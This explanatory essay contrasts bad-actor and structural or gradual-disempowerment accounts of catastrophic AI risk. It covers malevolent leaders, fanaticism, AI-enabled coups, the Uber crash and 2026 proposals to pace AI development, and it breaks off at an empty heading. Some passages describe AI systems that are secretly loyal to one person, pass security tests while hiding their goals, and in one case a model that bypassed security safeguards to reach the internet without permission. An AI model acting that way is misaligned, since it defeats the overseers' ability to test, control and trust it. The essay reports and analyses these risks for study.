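# Structural and gradual-disempowerment views of AI risk, against views that centre on bad actors

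## The case that dangerous people are the main threat

People who study catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, disagree about what would cause it as well as how likely it is. The bad-actor view holds that the main cause would be the motives of particular people or small groups, such as a dictator, a fanatical movement, or a few officials who use AI to take over a state. Its critics point to situations that push ordinary people towards catastrophe, such as competition between firms and states, or institutions that stop needing people.

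Three kinds of cause come up throughout the debate. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways nobody intended. Causes are structural when AI changes the incentives of people and organisations so that decisions that each look sensible add up to harm. The policy scholars Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe named the study of such causes the structural perspective in 2019. A later scenario, gradual disempowerment, describes a step-by-step loss of human influence that requires no bad actor. Real events combine these causes. For example, a general who orders a massacre with autonomous weapons is misusing them, but an arms race may be why they were deployed so early.

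Different writers use "worst-case outcome" to mean human extinction, permanent loss of human control over the future, or suffering on a vast scale. One of these can happen without the others, since people could lose control and still live comfortably, and a regime could keep its victims alive in order to torment them. The case that bad actors are the main threat is strongest when outcomes are judged by the suffering they involve.

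### Malevolent people and the road to power

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) presents a detailed psychological version of that case. It is based on four overlapping personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is the habit of manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with indifference to morality. Narcissism combines an inflated sense of one's importance with a craving for admiration. Psychopathy involves callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt. Sadism is pleasure in causing pain.

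Everyone falls somewhere on these scales, and mild forms, such as flattering a boss, are common. Althaus and Baumann reserve "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of very high levels of at least some of the traits, such as those who would kill old friends to secure their position.

Malevolent people are rare in the population, but Althaus and Baumann give two reasons to expect more of them among leaders. Machiavellian and narcissistic people tend to be obsessed with power and fame, so they try harder to get them, and their traits may also help them succeed. This advantage grows where the rule of law has broken down, because contenders who hesitate to betray or murder lose to those who don't. Althaus and Baumann cite supporting research on business, military and political leaders, but claim only that malevolent people "might" be overrepresented among such leaders.

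Dangerous people are also hard to spot. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Psychologists have mostly studied psychopaths in prison, who are the ones who got caught. A standard checklist for psychopathy has one group of items on cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and another on impulsivity, reactive anger and the absence of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think a person who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than one who scores high on both, because self-control keeps that person out of court and away from therapists. The remedy they favour most is therefore to develop tests of malevolence that a clever subject cannot fake, for use on candidates for high office, chief executives and the people whose feedback steers powerful AI systems. No such test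 existed when they wrote, and they recognised that a government could use one to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

### What the historical record can support

Proponents of this view mainly cite Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on former comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had the men behind the 1944 attempt on his life hanged with piano wire and filmed as they died. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, recalled that Hitler had the film shown again and again. Between them, the three men were directly involved in the Second World War, the Holocaust, the Great Terror, the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution.

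That is a correlation drawn from a handful of dead men whom nobody can now examine, and Althaus and Baumann are frank about its limits. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and overlook it in leaders who did good. Absolute power may also have made these men worse than they were when they started. The best reply compares leaders who inherited a similar system: Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less damage. This holds ideology roughly steady, though not much else, since the Soviet Union of the 1980s was a very different country from that of the 1930s. (Scholars have also tested on larger samples whether individual leaders change outcomes.)

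Even advocates of work on malevolent leaders, such as Althaus and Baumann, concede that economic, political, cultural and other systemic forces largely shape history, and that fanatical ideologies have plausibly mattered much more than the personalities of individuals. They conjecture that malevolent leaders make great-power war, global totalitarianism and reckless decisions in a crisis more likely, but call the evidence for these links "fairly weak". They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability, while hardly anyone works on malevolence. This is an argument about where an extra researcher would do the most good, so it could be right even if structural forces cause most of the harm.

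Althaus and co-authors later addressed ideology directly in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026). They define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain of a doctrine, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. Fanatics need not have dark traits. Many followers of fanatical movements are ordinary people in search of meaning, and some will die for the cause, which self-centred people seldom do. The focus on ideology widens the bad-actor framing from a few abnormal leaders to whole movements.

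The essay's best-known finding is that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It counts 116 atrocities in that period that each killed more than 100,000 people and together killed 266 million. Those ten account for 181 million of the deaths, or 68 per cent.

Much depends on which events the list includes. Althaus and colleagues included only intentional mass killing. They counted the Holodomor, the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, because the evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They left out the famines of British India (25 to 30 million deaths) and China's Great Leap Forward (around 30 million) as unintended. They split the Second World War into three entries. The totals for the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and King Leopold's Congo include deaths from disease and hunger, which can seldom be separated from deaths by direct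 violence in nineteenth-century records.

The coding was informal. For each case, the authors gave their own "sense" of whether fanaticism was at least among the handful of most important causes. Eight cases met this standard, but not the Congo, which they attributed mainly to greed, or the First World War, which they attributed mainly to geopolitical competition. They say they are not historians, and they tested how much the count depended on the ranking method. If atrocities are ranked by the share of humanity killed, the Napoleonic Wars probably enter the list and the count falls from eight to seven.

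It looks well established that fanatical belief accompanied most of the deadliest deliberate killing of the past two centuries, but it is less clear how much of that killing it caused. Ranking fanaticism "among the handful" allows for several other major causes, and the essay itself describes power-seeking and competition between individuals and groups as present in essentially all atrocities. A second table, coded for competition, might show just as high a share. Because the list includes only atrocities, it also can't show how often fanatical movements end in mass killing, or how often rivalry without fanaticism does.

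Critics of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* questioned its choice of cases and its use of the label "fanaticism". One complained that it was circular to pick out intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. Althaus replied in the essay's discussion that people also kill intentionally for loot, strategy or personal ambition, and that the table includes two cases not driven mainly by fanaticism. This answers the charge of circularity. A doctoral student in sociology cited the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which between 500,000 and a million people died with Western encouragement, as evidence that a worldview that presents itself as rational and liberal can also accompany mass killing. A reply defending the essay attributed those massacres largely to fanatical anti-communism. That may be right, but a label broad enough to cover the conduct of both sides in the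 Cold War will fit a great many atrocities.

The table's omission of famines matters more for the dispute over AI. Its entries average about 18 million deaths, and the Great Leap Forward and the Indian famines each exceed that. A structural account would put such famines first, because nobody planned the deaths, which resulted from bad policy and indifferent institutions. Althaus replies partly that ideology contributed to the famines too. His more important argument is that sufficiently advanced technology will end death from hunger and disease, and that what happens afterwards will depend mostly on what powerful agents want, so deliberate killing is the better guide to the future. This assumes that powerful agents will be free to act on their wishes and that rivals will not compel them to act otherwise. It also leaves open where those wishes come from, and in a footnote Althaus and colleagues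 grant that evolutionary, economic and other structural forces will largely shape them.

### Why a sadist's rule could be worse than extinction

Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with two technologies. One is artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual work a person can, aligned in the narrow sense that it does what its user wants. The other is mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer of a person's mind to a computer, which would let the ruler live indefinitely. Every past tyrant has died, and many fell to foreign armies or their own subordinates first. A tyrant with both technologies would need no successor, face no rival power and rule a population unable to revolt.

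Althaus and Baumann conclude that permanent global rule of this kind would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived, because it would close off any better future. It would also carry a serious risk of astronomical suffering, since nobody would remain to restrain the ruler's cruelty. Whether it would be worse than extinction also depends on a moral judgment. Extinction would end suffering as well as destroy all future good, whereas a sadist's permanent regime would destroy most of the good and keep causing suffering, with technology that could greatly increase both the number of victims and how much they suffer. Anyone who thinks enough suffering can make a world worse than an empty one should rank such a regime below extinction, but someone who thinks survival is always better than extinction will disagree whatever the facts are.

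The factual premises are also open to doubt. A dictator can be malevolent without wanting pain for its own sake. A narcissist, for example, might want the public's adoration more than its suffering. Althaus and colleagues think most malevolent people have selfish, opportunistic aims and could perhaps be bought off. They worry more about fanatics. Althaus writes in *David Althaus's Shortform* that fanatics may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who can come to include nearly everyone outside the faith.

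To find out how common such attitudes are, Althaus and colleagues surveyed 1,084 people. They counted only respondents who said that we should create hell if it did not exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 per cent did so in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These figures suggest that the wish for endless punishment is not confined to a few disturbed people, although answering a survey commits no one to acting, and few of these respondents would create a hell if they could.

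If this is the worst case, research on making AI do what its user wants does not prevent it and could make it easier to bring about. An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is not an accident in the sense defined above. But bad character can also cause accidents. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent developers to take more risks and ignore warning signs, which would make them more likely to build a system that escapes human control.

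### How one person could do without supporters

Would-be tyrants have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and each group can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. It assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. No such systems existed when it was published. The report describes three routes to power.

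The most direct route to a coup is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with machines that follow his orders, and strikes or civil disobedience would then do much less to stop him. After the coup, he could replace his allies too.

The second route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company replaces its engineers with obedient AI systems, then tells them to build a new generation that covertly serves him. Each generation designs the next and passes on the loyalty, until an army buys the resulting systems and puts them into robots and drones. The systems pass the security tests and wait, and nobody but the executive needs to know about the loyalty. Forethought points to experiments in which researchers had already produced "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goals until they get a chance to act on them.

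The remaining route is exclusive access. If AI takes over AI research, the leading project may pull far ahead of its rivals, and a few executives or officials could cite security to reserve its best systems for themselves. They might use these systems to design new weapons without human staff who could blow the whistle, or to hack into a state's existing autonomous forces. Capturing part of the army could be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening.

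None of this is an estimate of how likely a coup is. The report adds a mechanism to the case from history, one that does not depend on the plotter's personality. Someone could seize power out of ambition, fear of a rival, or a sincere belief that the country needed saving, and screening for sadism would not catch them. The report also suggests that leaders may never think of seizing power unless they see a clear chance. Forethought's remedies therefore aim to limit opportunity: audits for hidden loyalties, rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, several independent suppliers of military AI, and a ban on any one person controlling enough of it to take over.

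The chance to seize power can also arise before anyone has planned to do so. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military wants AI-controlled robots quickly as tension with a foreign rival rises. The head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Each decision has an ordinary motive, but together they produce an army that will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

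## Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, offered a general way to analyse cases like Forethought's robot army. Most analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policymakers then target that step, for example with ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits. The chain is often much longer, and governments could intervene earlier.

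Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse, accident and structural perspectives by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. Someone worried about misuse wants to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology. Someone worried about accidents wants a more careful or competent engineer. Both assume that the harm would be much less likely if a single agent behaved differently. Someone who takes the structural perspective assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

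Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply the claim to many situations, but not all, and want the structural perspective to "complement" the study of misuse and accidents. Their article is not mainly about extinction. Its gravest example is nuclear war, and the others include monopolies, lost privacy and a fatal car crash. Setting their argument against Althaus and Baumann's scenario of permanent tyranny extends it to much higher stakes.

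### Technology and incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as their historical example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railway timetables were so interdependent that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. This left little time for caution, even for governments that mainly wanted to defend themselves, and so helped to start and widen the war. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful for illustrating a structural cause than for explaining the war.

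AI could put similar pressure on nuclear powers. Deterrence depends on second-strike forces, the weapons a state could still use to retaliate after a surprise attack. Better data collection and analysis might let a rival track missiles and submarines that were previously safe from attack. A state that feared losing these weapons would then have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. AI could therefore make war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

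Zwetsloot and Dafoe see the same kind of pressure in cyber operations. If AI strengthens attackers more than defenders, states have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance, and a crisis can escalate faster. In the economy, AI may favour big companies by increasing returns to scale, which could lead to monopoly without any company breaking a rule.

Incentives also shape how people build and use AI. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by operating "at machine speed". Policymakers like Work know that such weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but they may accept that risk if the contest is close enough.

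### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's most detailed example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car detected her early enough to stop, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake, they write, because they feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

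The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report nine months after their article appeared. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports only part of their account, because the perception system failed as well as the judgment of the people who set up the brakes. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, never as a pedestrian, and failed to predict her path. When it determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when that would only soften a crash, and relied on the human operator to step in. Uber had also deactivated the Volvo's own collision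 warning and emergency braking during self-driving tests.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the board also faulted Arizona's oversight of testing and the inadequate safety culture at Uber's self-driving unit, which had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked on the one who remained. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, as Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) reported.

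Sumwalt's chain is very close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's. But the board's findings do not mention competitors or the chief executive, so they do not confirm the market and career pressures that the article puts at the start of its chain.

The crash also illustrates the claim that changing one agent would make little difference. A different operator might well have saved Herzberg. But the NTSB regarded long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation, and Uber was running a fleet of these cars with one person in each. Replacing this operator would have done little to reduce the chance that another car would kill someone.

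### When one actor makes a difference

As an invented example, suppose that ten rivals are developing a dangerous technology. Each has a 20 per cent chance of taking a disastrous shortcut, and their choices are independent. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.8 to the tenth power, or 10.7 per cent, so the chance of at least one disaster is 89.3 per cent. Making one rival perfectly safe lowers that only to 86.6 per cent, while cutting everyone's chance from 20 to 5 per cent lowers it to 40.1 per cent. A reformer who made rivals perfectly safe one at a time would have to do so for eight of the ten to get below 40.1 per cent.

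When a single actor dominates, the risk depends entirely on that actor's character. Forethought's coup scenarios come close to this case, because one leader or company has far more powerful AI than anyone else.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the rivals are equal. If nine of them each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and the tenth, a fanatic, has a 90 per cent chance, the total risk is 93.7 per cent. Stopping the fanatic alone reduces it to 37 per cent. A bad-actor account fits this case well, even though there are ten competitors.

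The calculation also depends on the ten companies acting independently, whereas real rivals watch each other. One company that cuts corners may push the rest to do the same, and a careful one may make caution easier for others. If all ten always made the same choice, the chance of disaster would be 20 per cent, the same as for one company. The example also assumes that somebody can lower everyone's risk at once. Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can sometimes do this, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that regulators often lack money and expertise. Between countries, no authority has power over all the competitors.

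Economists have used heads of state to test how replaceable individuals are. Growth affects who stays in power, so simply comparing growth under different leaders would mislead. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes, for example, that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the state of the economy, so a shift in growth afterwards is evidence that the leader made a difference.

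According to Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken's data covered 1,108 leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 65 died in office of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Jones and Olken found robust evidence that leaders affect economic growth, most strongly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. They found no significant effect in democracies, but that result comes from only 22 leaders, which may be too few to detect a modest effect.

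This counts against any general claim that individuals are interchangeable, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not make that claim. It suggests that a person's importance depends on the constraints around the office, which are part of the structure. The result for autocracies fits Althaus and Baumann's worry about dictators. But economic growth is very different from mass killing or a lost war, and an autocrat who can ruin an economy may have little influence over an arms race with other states. We also can't infer from a study of national leaders what would happen if one of several competing AI companies got a more cautious chief executive.

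### A perspective or a category

The Uber crash involved a distracted operator, a faulty classifier and a company that tolerated too much risk. Disasters often involve incompetence and bad incentives, and sometimes malice, so it can seem arbitrary to label one "structural" and another "accident" or "misuse". Each disaster could be labelled by its most important cause, but people seldom agree on how to measure importance.

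*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post on which the researcher Jess Whittlestone collaborated, treats structure primarily as a perspective for examining any risk, including misuse and accidents. On this reading, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and whether changing them would reduce it more than other measures would, but not what proportion of existential risk is structural.

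The reply meets the objection, but a perspective that applies to every risk cannot show that structural causes outweigh bad actors. Showing that requires evidence for a claim about a specific danger, for example that replacing one general would leave the chance of war unchanged.

The labels also affect who gets the blame. The AI researcher David Krueger objects to "accident" because it makes a danger that developers should have seen coming sound unpredictable. In the discussion of his *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), Rohin Shah replied that calling a risk "structural" may excuse people even more. Shah noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas a "structural" problem sounds like nobody's fault. Krueger thought this was a good point, but worried that without the word "structural" people would tell developers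 to be more careful and overlook their incentives not to be.

Steven Byrnes defended the older distinction because newcomers often assume that an AI catastrophe means somebody wanted one, and they need a term for an AI that kills everyone against its operators' wishes.

A participant in the discussion of *Clarifications* pointed out that lawyers have a finer scale. It runs from intent, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents nobody could have expected. Engineers who turn off a safety system to please their bosses are probably reckless or negligent. The pressure on them helps explain what they did, but they can still be to blame for it.

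### The 2026 calls to slow down together

By 2026 many people inside AI companies were describing their own situation as a structural problem. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). In the letter, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

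Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem using a term from game theory for a situation in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had earlier listed what escaping it would require: a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, the technical means to monitor them, and a credible way to punish violators. The letter asks for help with the groundwork.

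Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, divides the task more precisely, into three steps, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). The first is to give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which he committed Anthropic to doing whatever its rivals did. The second, setting common limits on the speed of progress, would need coordination among companies in democracies, with government support. The third would need agreement with authoritarian states.

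In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a pause in AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", partly to keep authoritarian states from building the technology first. Amodei proposed a federal law to require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. The law Amodei wants would make every company wait 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). If competition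 is the main reason for the difference, Anthropic is willing to wait four to six times as long when its rivals must wait too. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experiment that may grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate and wants the companies to stop.

These delays also count against the strongest version of the structural argument, which holds that competition prevents any company from holding back. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Both did so anyway, though only briefly.

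Amodei also thinks that one company's good conduct can spread. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If this works, the rivals are not independent, and one careful company also lowers the risk from the others. Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad bargain because it draws rivals into a race to superintelligence in exchange for safety standards that are still far too low.

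David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Regulatory capture is when an industry turns regulation to its own advantage, for instance through rules that only established companies can afford to follow. In September, Sacks had asked why AI companies needed the government's approval to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Competitive pressure is a reasonable answer, but the plan could still be regulatory capture, since a rule can reduce a shared danger and also protect the companies that asked for it.

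Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and doubts that the industry should police itself. Having the state police it is also risky, because Amodei's plan would let the government block dangerous training, and a president who wanted exclusive use of the best systems could abuse that power to block training at every company but one.

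## How Kulveit and colleagues say people could lose influence without a villain

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural risk end in crashes, monopolies and wars. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to a larger loss, humanity's influence over its own future. In their scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because each benefits, and eventually people have too little influence left to change course. This happens without a dictator seizing power or an AI system rebelling.

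Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI systems. They call an economy or a state aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. An AI system could therefore do exactly what its owner asks while the economy gradually gives people less of what they want. Better-behaved AI alone would not prevent this.

### The six claims

The argument runs through six claims. Some describe the world as it is and others predict what AI will do to it.

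| Claim | Observation or forecast |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, states and other large systems broadly serve people, though nothing guarantees it. | Observation, true on average and with terrible exceptions |
| 2. People keep these systems in line by deliberate acts such as voting, and also because the systems need human work and thought. | Observation, though how much each contributes is a reading of history |
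| 3. If the systems need people less, people will find it harder to keep them in line. | Forecast |
| 4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. | The harmful rewards are an observation, AI's effect a forecast |
| 5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when a rich industry buys political influence. | Observation, extended into a forecast |
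| 6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive. | Forecast |

The forecasts also assume that AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. If there were a large class of essential work that AI could not do, institutions would still need people to do it. When earlier machines such as the loom and the calculator took over narrow tasks, people could move to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may be able to do the complex work too.

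Kulveit and colleagues call the risk "substantial" but put no number on it. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. 80,000 Hours says in *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide for people choosing careers, that it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

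People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions by being needed. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated even if no minister cares about them, and a general has a reason not to give orders that his soldiers would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed protects people more than voting does. They think this protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

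Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee as their example from the economy. Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply it because they want to be paid, and customers can pay because others pay for their work. If AI does the work, people earn less and have less to spend, so producers have less reason to make what people want. Strikes lose their force when employers can replace the strikers with AI, and an industry that many workers avoid on moral grounds can use AI instead.

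No company has to want this result. A company that keeps people in charge of investments and supplies may lose business to a rival whose AI decides faster. Employers can copy an AI worker for the cost of the computing, and they don't have to pay it a minimum wage. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to make worthless, which speeds up the replacement. People may get no early warning from falling wages. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues include, pay rises while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapses before AI can do everything.

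Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture, treating beliefs, customs and art as things that spread by being copied. Until now the copying has needed people, so an ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. This set a rough limit on the harm it could do. If AI systems come to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could outlast the people who believed it.

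Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's system. The harm was small. People did much of the spreading, so although machines reproduce the pattern easily, Sydney is not yet an example of a culture that can do without people.

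States have needed their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, think this need did much to make governments provide public schooling, widen political rights and otherwise respond to their citizens. AI could supply the revenue and do the work of officials and police, and a government that refused to use it might fall behind its rivals. As states came to need their citizens less, this check on rulers would weaken even if every leader respected the constitution. Forethought's coup scenarios involve the same loss, but in them a leader sets out to exploit it.

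The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by outside income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Because it taxes them little, they have less influence over it and tend to take less part in politics. It can also spend the money on keeping the elite and the army loyal. A state funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position.

The comparison with oil states supports only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks. AI could end that need too, so the danger may be greater than the record of oil states suggests.

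### A remedy that moves the problem

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state made up for lost wages by taxing AI wealth and sharing it out, people would have to rely on the state instead of the economy for protection. Citizens would depend on the government for their living just as it stopped depending on their taxes, so they would lose their economic leverage over it. Redistribution would then protect people only as long as something else kept the government responsive to them.

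Kulveit and colleagues see the same difficulty with other remedies. A state that regulates AI-made media to protect people from manipulation also gains power over what they read and say. Giving citizens more direct control of the state would make it more responsive, but also give more power to whoever or whatever shapes the citizens' opinions.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many live mainly on state payments and do no paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But they are a minority in countries that depend on other people's work, and most of those workers expect to draw a pension themselves. No country has had a whole population with no labour to withhold, so it is unknown whether votes alone would protect one.

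### Richer people with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms. In an invented example of relative disempowerment alone, an economy's output grows from 100 to 1,000, at constant prices, while the spending that people direct grows from 70 to 140. People can buy twice as much, but their share of spending falls from 70 to 14 per cent. All other spending grows from 30 to 860. If AI systems direct most of that, producers will mainly serve those systems.

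Nobody has to be poorer in this example, so few people might object. Kulveit and colleagues compare the loss of cultural influence to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal in the surrounding countries.

Whether such a future would be a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it chooses. The advisers at 80,000 Hours accept that some versions could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems run society for people and those people are happy.

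People would be disempowered in absolute terms only if their 140 no longer bought what they need. AI businesses might bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials. If necessities tripled in price and people spent everything on them, their 140 would buy only what about 47 bought before. Suppliers might also abandon human customers for more profitable ones and let the infrastructure that people rely on decay. Governments would also have to fail to prevent this, for example by reserving farmland or rationing energy. People's shrinking share of spending makes this outcome easier to imagine but does not make it happen, and fast growth could make many necessities cheaper.

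### Labour's share of American output

Kulveit and colleagues cite labour's share of US GDP as evidence that the economy still runs on human work. They describe this share as "remarkably stable" at around 60 per cent for over a century. The newest official figure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), is lower. Workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

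The gap between 60 and 53 is not in itself evidence of a fall, because the two figures measure different things. Kulveit and colleagues' figure is for the whole economy, while the bureau's covers only businesses outside farming, which produced about 76 per cent of GDP in 2025. Excluding government lowers labour's share, because pay makes up much of government's measured output. The bureau's figure also leaves out owner-occupied housing, which raises labour's share because such housing generates almost no wages. The bureau has to estimate what self-employed people earn from their work, and assumes they make as much per hour as employees.

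The trend within the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own series is better evidence. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, charts a decline from 65 per cent in the early 1950s to 54.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Small recent changes mean little because the bureau revises its data. Its August figure of 52.9 per cent for the second quarter came before one revision, and the next is due on 8 December. But the series has fallen by about 12 percentage points in seven decades, so it is hard to call it stable.

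This weakens the premise but gives the forecast little support. A decline that long has many possible causes besides AI, and Americans are still working, with total hours in these businesses up 0.2 per cent over the latest year. Real hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent and output per hour by 2.1 per cent, so workers gained while their share shrank. That resembles relative disempowerment on a small scale, except that the rest of the income went largely to owners and investors, who are also people. Labour's share would fall whether income shifted from workers to shareholders or from people to machines.

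### Evidence from chatbot users

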